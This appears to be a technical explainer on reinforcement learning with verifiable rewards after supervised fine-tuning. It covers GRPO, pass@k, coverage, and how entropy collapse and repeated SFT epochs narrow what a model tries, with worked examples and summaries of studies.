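# Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning: how the starting model's exploration and pass@k limit the result

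## Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and pass@k

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers usually make them from a general-purpose language model in two stages. The model first learns to reproduce worked solutions, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It then goes through reinforcement learning, where it generates its own solutions and receives a reward for correct ones. Reinforcement learning starts from a checkpoint (a saved state of the model) from fine-tuning, and a developer with several checkpoints has to choose one.

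The checkpoint with the highest test score after supervised fine-tuning can be the wrong one to choose for reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical reasoning. Some runs repeated a smaller set of examples, and others used each example once. On a test of 500 competition problems, the runs without repetition scored 5 per cent lower than those with it after fine-tuning, but 5.94 per cent higher after the same reinforcement learning. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, varied the fine-tuning objective instead of the data. For one small model, the objective that gave the best score before reinforcement learning gave the worst score after it. Scores before and after reinforcement learning do often rise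 together, so the cases where the order reverses need explaining.

### What each stage optimises

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large body of text. The result is the base model. SFT keeps the same objective and changes the text: Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, describe both stages as next-token prediction on a fixed, external dataset. In SFT that dataset consists of problems with solutions, which people or stronger models have written. For a problem x and a solution with tokens y_1 to y_T, training lowers the loss

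−[log π(y_1 | x) + log π(y_2 | x, y_1) + … + log π(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})],

where π stands for the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. The loss falls when the supplied solution becomes more probable. A different solution that is equally correct does nothing for it. Every token counts, too, so a turn of phrase can matter as much as the decisive step of the argument.

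Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the supplied solution with a check. The model generates a complete attempt, or rollout, and a program compares the final answer with a reference answer or, for code, runs the attempt against tests. The reward r is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails. Training maximises the expected reward, J = E[r], averaged over the training problems and the model's attempts at them. Since r is either 0 or 1, J is the average chance that a single attempt succeeds. The same quantity measured on test problems is pass@1, the usual test score. The model trains on its own attempts, so the training data changes as the model changes, and a solution that the model never generates cannot earn a reward.

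In RLVR, the reward is "verifiable" because a program checks the response, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a second model to estimate how much people would like it. Verma (2026) draws this distinction in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), using a program wherever one exists prevents noise from a reward model from dominating the training signal.

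Actual pipelines have more stages than this. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one in full. The Allen Institute for AI pre-trained its Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them for two shorter stages, first on selected data such as mathematics and code and then on long documents. It then applied SFT, direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse responses) and RLVR. For the 32-billion-parameter version, producing the base model took about 47 days and everything after it took about nine.

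### Why imitation usually comes first

A base model is an awkward starting point for RLVR because it may respond to a question with more questions, or put the answer where the checking program cannot find it. SFT teaches the model a consistent format and gets it to regularly write long chains of reasoning, with checks and second attempts. Reinforcement learning also needs some initial successes to learn from. On difficult problems, where the model earns no useful reward, SFT can supply abilities that reinforcement learning struggles to discover (*Primitives and Paths*, 2026).

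The best-known example of this order is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its developers first skipped SFT, however, and applied reinforcement learning directly to the pre-trained model DeepSeek-V3-Base (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). They hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model's exploration, since the solutions people write often leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn. They used a short template to prompt the model for its reasoning first and its answer second, and gave equal weight in the reward to a correct answer and the right format. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to write long chains of reasoning in which it checked its steps and explored alternatives, but its text was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

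Even without SFT, the base model had already seen a good deal of mathematics and code in pre-training, as well as some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues think this exposure enabled it to generate plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning could then select.

DeepSeek trained R1 with a small round of SFT, the "cold start", before reinforcement learning. It sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators and a language model then rewrote these solutions in a more conversational style, which yielded thousands of examples. The reinforcement learning that followed included an extra reward for staying in one language. A second round of SFT combined reasoning problems with writing and general questions, and a second round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness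 and harmlessness. DeepSeek says it added the cold start mainly for the user's experience, because people find a consistent language and a first-person train of thought easier to follow. This is a weaker claim than the one later attached to the recipe, that reinforcement learning needs SFT to work.

### One step of GRPO

Both DeepSeek models used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that many studies of RLVR have since adopted. A step begins with the current model making a group of attempts at the same problem. Guo and colleagues used 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, i.e. 512 attempts per step. The checking program gives each attempt its reward. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each attempt and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage:

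A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

where G is the size of the group. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and attempts with a negative one less probable.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average and the group provides no learning signal.

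The group average replaces the separate value model used in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO derives. The value model estimates how much reward to expect and is usually similar in size to the model being trained, so removing it saves memory and computation. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, which limits how much one update can gain from changing the model's probabilities, and it can add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Guo and colleagues made this penalty small and replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, so the model could still move far from its starting point over a long run.

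The procedure assigns a single advantage to the whole attempt, so every token in a correct attempt gets the same positive advantage, including those in wrong turns. An attempt that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning gets the same reward as one that reaches it through sound reasoning.

### Pass@k

Pass@1 measures the average success rate of a single attempt, so two very different models can have the same value. Suppose model A always solves half of the problems in a set and never solves the other half, while model B solves each problem on half of its attempts. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but with five attempts per problem, A still solves half of the set and B solves about 97 per cent of it. B is also a much better starting point for GRPO on these problems. Nearly all of its groups would contain both successes and failures, whereas each of A's groups would contain only successes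 or only failures, so A would learn nothing from them.

Pass@k captures this difference. It is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. The direct way to measure it is to draw k attempts per problem and count the solved problems, but the count can vary a great deal from one draw to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore generated a larger number n of attempts per problem (200 in their case), counted the number c of correct ones and computed

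pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that are all wrong. The fraction is thus the chance that a random selection of k attempts contains no success.

If n = 10 attempts include c = 2 correct ones and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five attempts, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them include no correct attempt. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. With k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, so pass@1 is 0.2. Chen and colleagues show that putting this success rate into 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, which gives 0.67, is a biased way to estimate pass@5. The result is too low on average because an overestimate of the success rate raises it by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it.

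Researchers use pass@k at large k to estimate which problems a model can solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model may be capable of solving a hard problem even if it fails on most attempts, and that an average over single attempts hides this capability. They therefore count a problem as within a model's potential scope if any of the k attempts is correct. This measure is not very informative about practical use, where someone still has to find a correct attempt among the k.

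A model's "reach" has no natural boundary. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which approaches 1 as k grows for any p above zero. With a p of one in a thousand, the chance is about 10 per cent at k = 100, 63 per cent at k = 1,000 and close to certainty at k = 10,000. A language model gives at least a minute probability to every sequence of tokens, unless the sampling settings cut off the least likely ones. Yue and colleagues grant that with an astronomically large k even tokens drawn at random would produce a correct solution, but reply that the values they use, such as 128 or 1,024, are well within practical limits. That is a fair reply, but it means that a model's "ceiling" depends on the number of attempts as well as on the model. Studies differ in the number they use, and Bansal and colleagues, for instance,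 stop at k = 32.

In mathematics, an attempt can reach the correct final answer by luck, and more attempts produce more lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. Lucky success is much less likely in programming, where an attempt must pass a whole set of tests.

### Entropy, sharpening and expansion

How much a model gains from extra attempts depends on how much the attempts differ, which is usually measured by entropy. At each position in a text, the model gives each possible next token a probability p, and the entropy is H = −Σ p log p, summed over those tokens. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, is log 2 if two tokens share it equally, and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. When it is very low, the attempts are nearly identical, so a hundred of them achieve little more than one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training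 of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy to compare how certain a model is after pre-training, after SFT and after reinforcement learning.

The success of repeated sampling depends on coverage, which is how much probability the model gives to good solutions. A theoretical result known as the coverage principle ties the same quantity to success in later training. High entropy alone is not enough, since a model that chose uniformly from its whole vocabulary would have the highest possible entropy and would write gibberish. Entropy can also change without any training, through the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or concentrates the model's probabilities while it generates text. Chen and colleagues advise choosing the temperature separately for each k, because more varied attempts help when k is large. Two pass@k values are therefore hard to compare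 without knowing the temperatures used.

Reinforcement learning can affect pass@1 and pass@k differently. Bansal and colleagues call the effect sharpening when pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k barely changes or even falls, and expansion when pass@k at large k rises. In an example of sharpening, training raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 20 attempts to 18 in 20. Pass@1 improves greatly, but pass@256 hardly changes because the earlier model would almost certainly have solved the problem within 256 attempts. In an example of expansion, another problem goes from no successes in 256 attempts to one in ten, so pass@256 rises.

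Both terms describe measured scores, not changes inside the model. A problem that the model solves once in a million attempts looks unsolvable at k = 256. If training raised that rate to one in ten, the gain would count as expansion, even though the model already had some chance of producing the solution before training.

Papers often use "base model" to mean whatever model reinforcement learning started from, even if it was already fine-tuned. Yue and colleagues, for example, start from pre-trained models in their mathematics experiments but from fine-tuned models in their programming and visual reasoning experiments. Reinforcement learning may raise pass@k above the fine-tuned model's without raising it above the original pre-trained model's, since fine-tuning may have lowered pass@k first.

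## Why reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to start from

GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, so a group in which all attempts fail, or all succeed, adds nothing to the update. How often this happens depends on the model's chance of success, so the choice of starting checkpoint affects how many groups contribute to the updates early in training.

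### How often a group carries a signal

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a particular problem succeeds, and G the number of attempts in a group. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G. The group is therefore informative with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

The strength of the signal also depends on how evenly the rewards split. If a share s of the attempts in a group succeeds, the variance of their rewards is s(1 − s), which is zero when s is 0 or 1 and largest when s is one half. The average of s over many groups is p, and the average of s² is p² + p(1 − p)/G. Subtracting the second from the first gives the expected variance within a group:

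p(1 − p)(G − 1)/G.

Aphale and Liu (2026) derive this formula in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They show that the variance limits learning, because the expected squared size of the update from a problem cannot exceed a constant times the variance. For groups of eight, the two formulas give the following values.

| Chance of success p | Informative groups | Groups generated per informative one | Expected reward variance |
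|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 125 | 0.0009 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 13 | 0.0087 |
| 10% | 57% | 1.8 | 0.079 |
| 50% | 99.2% | 1.0 | 0.219 |

When p is small, the share of informative groups is close to 8p, so raising p from 0.1 to 1 per cent makes them almost ten times as common. Raising it from 10 to 50 per cent less than doubles their number. Getting training started therefore depends much more on whether the model occasionally solves a problem than on whether it does so reliably.

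Aphale and Liu analyse GRPO's advantages before division by the group's standard deviation. After that division, the average squared advantage is 1 in every informative group, whether one of eight attempts succeeded or four did, so the share of informative groups is a better guide to the signal than the variance.

They also define a threshold, p\*(G), as the success rate below which most groups carry no signal. For groups of eight (G = 8), it is 0.083. At that rate, half of the groups contain no success, since 0.917^8 is 0.50. Nearly all the others are informative, because the chance of eight successes in a row is about two in a billion. The threshold is 0.159 for groups of four, 0.042 for groups of 16 and 0.021 for groups of 32, or roughly 0.69/G once groups are large. The share of informative groups changes gradually around the threshold. At a success rate of 5 per cent, a third of groups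 of eight are still informative.

Since doubling the group size only halves the threshold, Aphale and Liu conclude that a model far below it cannot recover through larger groups alone. That seems too strong. At a success rate p of 2 per cent, 15 per cent of groups of eight are informative, compared with 73 per cent of groups of 64. The larger groups require eight times as many attempts, and the number of successes per attempt is the same. A developer can therefore get a signal by sampling more, but the number of attempts needed rises in inverse proportion to p.

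### A higher score and a worse starting point

All these formulas apply to one problem at a time. Aphale and Liu put the average pass@1 over a test set into them, which is reliable only if the problems are about equally hard for the model. A variation on the earlier example of models A and B, with unequal scores, shows how large the resulting error can be.

Suppose checkpoint A always solves 40 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest, while checkpoint B solves each problem one time in five. A developer who compares pass@1 will choose A, which scores 40 per cent against B's 20. With more attempts per problem, A still solves 40 per cent, but B solves 49 per cent with three attempts and about 97 per cent with 16 (1 − 0.8^16).

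With groups of eight, about 83 per cent of B's groups are informative (1 − 0.8^8 − 0.2^8). None of A's are, so A stays at 40 per cent throughout training. Applying the formula to A's average success rate of 0.4 would have wrongly predicted that 98 per cent of its groups were informative. Any error from using the average is an overestimate, because a mixture of very easy and very hard problems produces more groups in which every attempt has the same result than a set of problems at the average difficulty does.

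We can calculate the share of informative groups without knowing p for each problem. The chance of at least one success in G attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^G, is pass@G. Averaged over the problems, the share is therefore pass@G minus the share of groups in which every attempt succeeds. For B this is 83 per cent minus almost nothing, and for A it is 40 per cent minus 40 per cent, or zero. So unlike pass@1, pass@k with k near the size of a training group directly indicates how much learning signal there is, provided that the model has not already mastered the problems.

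Real checkpoints lie between A and B, and developers often select training problems to suit the checkpoint. Aphale and Liu generated 16 attempts per problem with a checkpoint from the middle of their range and kept the problems with between 1 and 14 successes. Another approach is to generate the groups first and discard those in which every attempt received the same reward. Both methods waste less of each batch, but they also exclude the problems that the model never solves, which would leave A with no problems at all.

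A model can also start with enough successes to learn from and then lose them during training. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model with six variants of RLVR. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps and stayed near zero. Its attempts had begun to reach the length limit, and the share with an answer in the required box fell from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent. Nearly every attempt now failed, so most updates had no differences in reward with which to correct the model. The model had probably not forgotten its mathematics in 400 steps, but under GRPO a correct solution without a boxed answer counts as a failure. The checkpoint that Aphale and Liu had fine-tuned longest also started above their threshold and fell below it during reinforcement learning.

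### Coverage and the number of attempts

The success rate p describes a model's own attempts, whereas supervised fine-tuning works with solutions from somewhere else. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, connect the two with what they call the coverage profile. Suppose that the training solutions come from a source π_D, which may be a group of people or a stronger model, and that π is the model trained on them. The coverage profile at scale N is

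Cov_N(π_D ‖ π) = Pr[ π_D(y | x) / π(y | x) ≥ N ],

where x is a random problem and y is a solution that the source writes for it. If the source writes a certain solution one time in ten and the model writes it one time in a thousand, the ratio is 100. That solution counts as missing at N = 50 but not at N = 200. Cov_N is the share of the source's solutions that are missing in this sense, so a low value means good coverage.

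The scale N corresponds to a number of attempts. Best-of-N sampling draws N attempts and keeps the one with the highest reward, so if the reward is 1 or 0, its success rate is pass@N. Chen and colleagues prove that with a number of attempts proportional to N, Best-of-N falls short of the source's reward by an amount on the order of Cov_N. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) gives the constants. If Cov_N is at most one half, 2N·log(1/ε) attempts are enough to come within Cov_N + ε of the source's reward, which is 921 attempts for N = 100 and ε = 0.01.

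A comparable number of attempts is also necessary, but only in the worst case. A model may reach correct answers through solutions the source would never produce, and its pass@k will then be better than its coverage profile suggests. The theorem concerns Best-of-N, not GRPO. Chen and colleagues write that the need for coverage in methods like GRPO is less well understood, though there is good reason to expect it, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every attempt fails. The coverage profile can rarely be measured because the source's exact probabilities are usually unknown, so Malladi and colleagues use pass@k at large k instead.

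### Why a lower loss can mislead

Supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log π(y | x), which can fall while coverage gets worse. Suppose there are two equally common types of problem, and each problem has only one correct solution, which the source always writes. Checkpoint C gives that solution a probability of 0.9 on the first type and 0.001 on the second. Checkpoint D gives it 0.02 on both. C has the lower loss (3.51 against 3.91) and a far higher pass@1 (45 per cent against 2). With 100 attempts per problem, however, C solves about 55 per cent of the problems and D about 87 per cent. At N = 100, C misses half of the source's solutions, because it gives them a probability below 1/100, while D misses none.

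C gets a lower loss for being nearly certain about the first type of problem, where extra certainty doesn't improve coverage. Chen and colleagues explain this statistically. The loss minus the source's own unpredictability is the mean of the logarithm of π_D/π, known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Coverage depends on how often the same ratio is very large, which the mean doesn't reliably indicate.

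The KL divergence of whole solutions tends to grow with their length, because small discrepancies at each token add up. Chen and colleagues prove that Cov_N is at most the KL divergence divided by (log N − 1), but this bound guarantees little when the divergence is large. A discrepancy of 0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens gives a divergence of 10, and N would have to be about 10^44 for the bound to guarantee a Cov_N of at most 0.1. In their experiments, where small models learned to find paths through graphs, the divergence grew with sequence length, but coverage did not get worse and repeated sampling worked well.

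A third difficulty is what statisticians call missing mass. Suppose the source gives a certain kind of response once in 1,000 cases. A set of 500 examples will more likely than not contain none, and a model that simply copies the observed frequencies will then give that response a probability of zero. Because the response does occur in the source, the model's KL divergence is infinite, even though its coverage falls by at most one in 1,000.

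In the graph experiments, KL divergence improved throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. Both predicted pass@N about equally well when N was small, and coverage predicted it better when N was large. A developer who stops training at the lowest loss may therefore keep a checkpoint that finds fewer solutions under repeated sampling than an earlier one.

Even so, the main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* implies that next-token prediction tends to produce coverage, although coverage is not part of its objective. For the model that best fits the training data, the bound on Cov_N shrinks as the number of examples grows, without the dependence on length that affects the KL divergence. Part of the bound shrinks further as N increases. This helps explain why pre-trained models are useful starting points. The theorem assumes that some model in the class being considered matches the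 source exactly. It does not guarantee that each further step of fine-tuning improves coverage, and in some cases in the graph experiments, further fine-tuning did not.

### Could a better algorithm do without coverage?

GRPO explores only by sampling from the current model. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask whether an algorithm that actively looks for new kinds of response could make up for a poor starting model. They measure the starting model's coverage by the largest value of

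π\*(y | x) / π_0(y | x)

over all problems and responses, where π_0 is the starting model and π\* is the best model attainable under a penalty for moving away from π_0. This coverage coefficient is, roughly, the number of responses one has to draw from the starting model before a high reward turns up by chance.

How much poor coverage matters depends on whether one counts the responses an algorithm generates or only those whose rewards it has to find out. Passive methods, which simply sample from the current model, can need about as many rewards as the coverage coefficient, while active methods can succeed with a number that does not depend on it. If rewards are harder to obtain than responses, for example because human experts have to grade each proof, a model with poor coverage is not necessarily a bad starting point.

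Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm in their framework must either look up rewards for a fixed fraction of all possible responses, which is infeasible for text, or generate a number of responses on the order of the coverage coefficient (up to a cap that depends on the penalty and the size of the model class). The proof uses a problem with a single good response, unknown to the algorithm, that the starting model almost never produces. The algorithm can try different parameter settings to find one that makes the response likely, but the number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Otherwise, it must keep sampling from the starting model until the response appears.

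The same paper gives an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to this limit. It draws many responses from the starting model but requests rewards only for those that differ enough from the ones it has already checked, so it needs little feedback. The number of responses it must generate still depends on coverage, which the theorem shows is unavoidable.

For RLVR, the limit on generation arguably matters most, because checking a final answer usually takes little compute compared with writing thousands of tokens of reasoning. An algorithm that reduces only the number of checks therefore saves little overall. Foster and colleagues find that exploring from partial solutions, instead of always starting afresh, can reduce the compute needed for generation. Under an additional assumption about what the models can represent, that compute then depends on the model's coverage of single steps.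 For example, if a solution requires 20 correct choices in a row and the model gets each one right half the time, the whole solution appears about once in a million attempts, although no single correct choice is rare.

The theory covers models much simpler than real ones, in which training in effect adjusts only the last layer while the features stay fixed. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the kind of obstacle that poor coverage creates than for how large that obstacle is in an actual training run.

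### How reinforcement learning uses up exploration

A good starting checkpoint soon loses its variety during reinforcement learning. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 pre-trained models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. Entropy fell sharply at the start of each run and kept falling towards zero, while test performance rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73 per cent of the entropy loss and 76 per cent of the performance gain. After 800 steps, both figures were above 90 per cent.

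Entropy tends to fall because the updates mostly favour tokens the model already prefers. Suppose a model chooses one token with a probability of 0.9 and another with 0.1. If training raises the common token's probability to 0.95, entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.20, but if it raises the rare token's probability to 0.2, entropy rises to 0.50. Cui and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the change in entropy is the negative of the covariance between a token's log-probability and the change that the update makes to its score before normalisation. In the simplest algorithms, the change in score is proportional to the advantage. A model that has learned anything useful tends to succeed with the tokens it already prefers. In their runs, the covariance stayed mostly positive, so entropy kept falling.

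They found that a simple curve with two fitted coefficients, a and b, describes the relation between test performance R and entropy H:

R = −a·exp(H) + b.

When the entropy H reaches zero, exp(H) is 1 and performance is b − a, which on this account is the ceiling for that model and training data. For example, with the invented values a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, performance is 24 per cent at an entropy of 0.6, 38 per cent at 0.1 and 40 per cent at zero. A model whose entropy has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1 can therefore gain only about two more percentage points, however long training continues.

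Cui and colleagues used the fit from the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models to predict performance over the next 200, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three reinforcement learning algorithms produced the same curve for the same model, which suggests that the coefficients depend more on the model and the data than on the algorithm. If that held generally, the starting model and the data would largely determine the outcome of a run.

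The law does not hold generally. Cui and colleagues restrict it to runs in which nothing counteracts the loss of entropy, and they cite other studies, with different models or with training data from outside the model, in which entropy behaved differently. They attribute the ceiling to the way language models lose entropy, not to reinforcement learning itself.

Later experiments support this caution. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with an added term that pushed entropy back up whenever it dropped below its initial level. Accuracy on a competition test kept rising while entropy stayed near that level, and finished higher than in the run without the term. A model can therefore improve without losing entropy. The ceiling b − a seems to describe what happens if a developer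 lets entropy collapse, and does not appear to limit how much a given starting model can improve otherwise.

Jin and colleagues also measured how entropy correlated with performance on seven tests. The correlation with average accuracy was strongly negative on one programming test (−0.89), clearly positive on an instruction-following test (0.63) and weak on most of the mathematics tests. If the law applied generally, it would have been negative on all seven. The correlation between entropy and pass@64 was positive on all five mathematics tests, though it ranged from 0.13 to 0.59. This fits the idea that varied attempts matter more when there are many of them.

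Entropy is hard to interpret partly because it combines different kinds of uncertainty. Yu and colleagues split the average token entropy into a part from successful attempts and a part from failed ones, and found that failed attempts usually had higher entropy. For example, if entropy is 0.6 in failures and 0.3 in successes, raising the success rate from 20 to 80 per cent lowers the overall entropy from 0.54 to 0.36, even if the successful attempts stay as varied as before. Some of the entropy lost in training is therefore uncertainty from failed attempts, which there is no reason to restore.

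Yu and colleagues compared six training variants and found that their ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. In one variant, entropy fell close to zero in the first quarter of training, yet the larger model still reached 71 per cent on the mathematics test. However, when they grouped correct solutions by strategy, the number of strategies in effective use had shrunk in every trained model for which they could report a result. They trained each variant only once, so small differences between the variants may be chance.

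Other researchers dispute the mechanism. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that Cui and colleagues' estimate of entropy change unreasonably assumes that different points in a text are equivalent. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces some of the drop in entropy to clipping, a limit GRPO inherits from PPO, and reports that adjusting it can prevent the collapse. More entropy is not always better. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes runs in which a looser clipping limit prevented the collapse but performance still stalled later, and argues that too much randomness weakens the learning signal. Some studies have improved performance by deliberately reducing entropy, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) treats whether entropy causally affects performance as an open question.

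The entropy law holds only in a narrower form than its formula suggests. Without countermeasures, RLVR tends to make a model's attempts more alike early in training, and most of the improvement comes in the same period. If a checkpoint starts with little variety among its correct solutions, a smaller loss of variety is enough to make its groups uniform. A developer cannot tell from H alone how close a checkpoint is to that point.

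### Progress from easier problems to harder ones

Training on one problem can change the model's success rate on another, because all problems share the model's parameters. For example, a model that learns to check its arithmetic on easy problems may begin to solve harder ones that it used to get wrong at the last step. The formulas for informative groups leave out this effect and treat each problem as if the model trained on it alone. Malladi and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that the initial success rate determines the signal available before any such transfer.

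On a problem with a success rate of 0.1 per cent, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight attempts contain a success to learn from. If training on other problems lifts the rate to 5 per cent, about a third of the groups do, and training on the problem itself begins to raise its success rate further. The lower bound of Foster and colleagues does not rule this out, because their proof uses a single problem, with no easier ones to learn from. A rare success also gets extra weight because its advantage is large.

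A low initial p therefore limits how much the model can learn from a problem at first, but its effect on the final result depends on the length of the run and on whether the training set contains problems of intermediate difficulty. If the model almost never succeeds on any training problem, it learns too little to transfer to others, and developers have to add easier problems or give credit for partial progress. Checkpoint A is stuck for the same reason despite its 40 per cent success rate, because it always solves the problems it can solve, so they produce no updates that could help with the rest.

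## How supervised fine-tuning can narrow what a model tries

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps changing a model after it has learned to reproduce an example. The loss for a token with probability p is −log p, which is 0.11 at p = 0.9 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, and reaches zero only at p = 1. Each further pass over the example therefore moves a little more probability from all other tokens to the one shown. This is usually harmless because most tokens in a solution have no sensible alternative, but where a solution could continue in several valid ways, it makes the model less likely to try the ones not shown.

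Suppose a problem can be solved either by algebra or by checking all the cases, and let q be the probability that the model begins with algebra. If the training data contain only an algebraic solution, the loss on this choice is −log q, which is lowest at q = 1, where the model never starts by checking cases. If they contain one solution of each kind, the average loss is −½ log q − ½ log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = ½, where the model starts with each method equally often.

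Many datasets lie in between, with both methods present but only one shown per problem. A model that could not tell the problems apart would get the lowest loss with q = ½ on all of them. After enough passes over the data, though, a model can memorize which method went with which problem, which lowers the loss further. It may then put almost all its probability on one method for a new problem because of some incidental resemblance to the old ones, such as similar wording.

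The effect on pass@k can be large. In a hypothetical test, only one of two methods works for each problem, and a model has a 40 per cent chance of picking the right one on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 0.40 and its pass@10 is 0.99. After further training, the model favours one method for each problem and chooses it 99 per cent of the time, but that method is right for only 55 per cent of the problems. Pass@1 rises to 0.55, but pass@10 falls to 0.59, because later attempts nearly always use the same method as the first.

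### Repeated passes over the same data

*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports this pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 12,000 competition problems. With each epoch (a complete pass over the training data), pass@1 on the test problems rose, while pass@k for k of 256 or more fell. The model answered without any reasoning, so the experiment shows growing overconfidence in answers but does not show what happens to the methods a model uses.

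*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of a choice between methods in a controlled experiment. Its artificial problems define variables in terms of one another, such as m = n + 12 and k = m + 3, and ask for the value of one of them. Two chains of definitions lead away from the starting variable, and only one reaches the target. In one dataset, the solutions work forward from the starting variable and take the correct branch without giving a reason. In the other, they work backward from the target, which removes the choice. Two small models trained on the backward solutions soon reached nearly perfect pass@k at every k and stayed there. When trained on the forward solutions, their pass@1 rose steadily, but their pass@k at larger k rose and then fell. By the end of training on the forward solutions, the models were as confident when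 they took the wrong branch as when they took the right one.

Backward solutions might have prevented the loss of coverage simply because working backwards is easier, so the experimenters also tried forward solutions with a short reason for each choice of branch. These prevented the loss too. Coverage apparently falls when the model has to imitate a choice without being able to learn what it depends on.

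Nguyen and colleagues found a similar result in school mathematics. They built two datasets, each with half of its solutions in prose and half in Python code. In one, each problem had solutions in only one style, while in the other, every problem had solutions in both. With one style per problem, pass@k at large k rose at first and then dropped sharply as training continued, and the model came to strongly favour either code or prose on each problem. With both styles, pass@k fell only slightly. Training on a dataset that is varied overall can therefore still narrow the model to one approach per problem.

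The model still seems to retain the approaches it has abandoned. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled from late checkpoints by choosing the first token at random from the eight most probable, pass@k recovered much of what it had lost. For budgets of 8 to 32 attempts, this worked better than raising the sampling temperature. Standard GRPO does not randomize the first token, so an approach that the model rarely starts with will rarely appear in its training, even if the model could still use it.

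### How much narrowing accuracy requires

Some loss of variety comes with improvement, since a model that stops making mistakes makes fewer kinds of attempt. Distinguishing this from unnecessary narrowing requires a complete list of the good options, which is rarely available for mathematics problems but is available for board games. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026) used noughts and crosses and three variants of it, in which a program can work out the best moves in a position.

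If a position has n legal moves, k of them optimal, and the model plays an optimal move with probability p, the largest possible entropy of its choice, in bits, is

H_max(p) = h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k),

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the move will be optimal at all. The other two terms describe a model that spreads its choices evenly within each group of moves. With seven legal moves and three optimal ones, the ceiling is 2.79 bits for a model that is right half the time and 1.58 bits for one that is always right. Perfect play still leaves room for a free choice among three moves.

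Sha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on such positions and tested it on 200 positions per game, half of them new, with eight samples each. Entropy fell steeply in the first few epochs, much faster than accuracy rose. Models trained on one optimal move per position often became nearly deterministic long before they played well, and ended up far below the ceiling.

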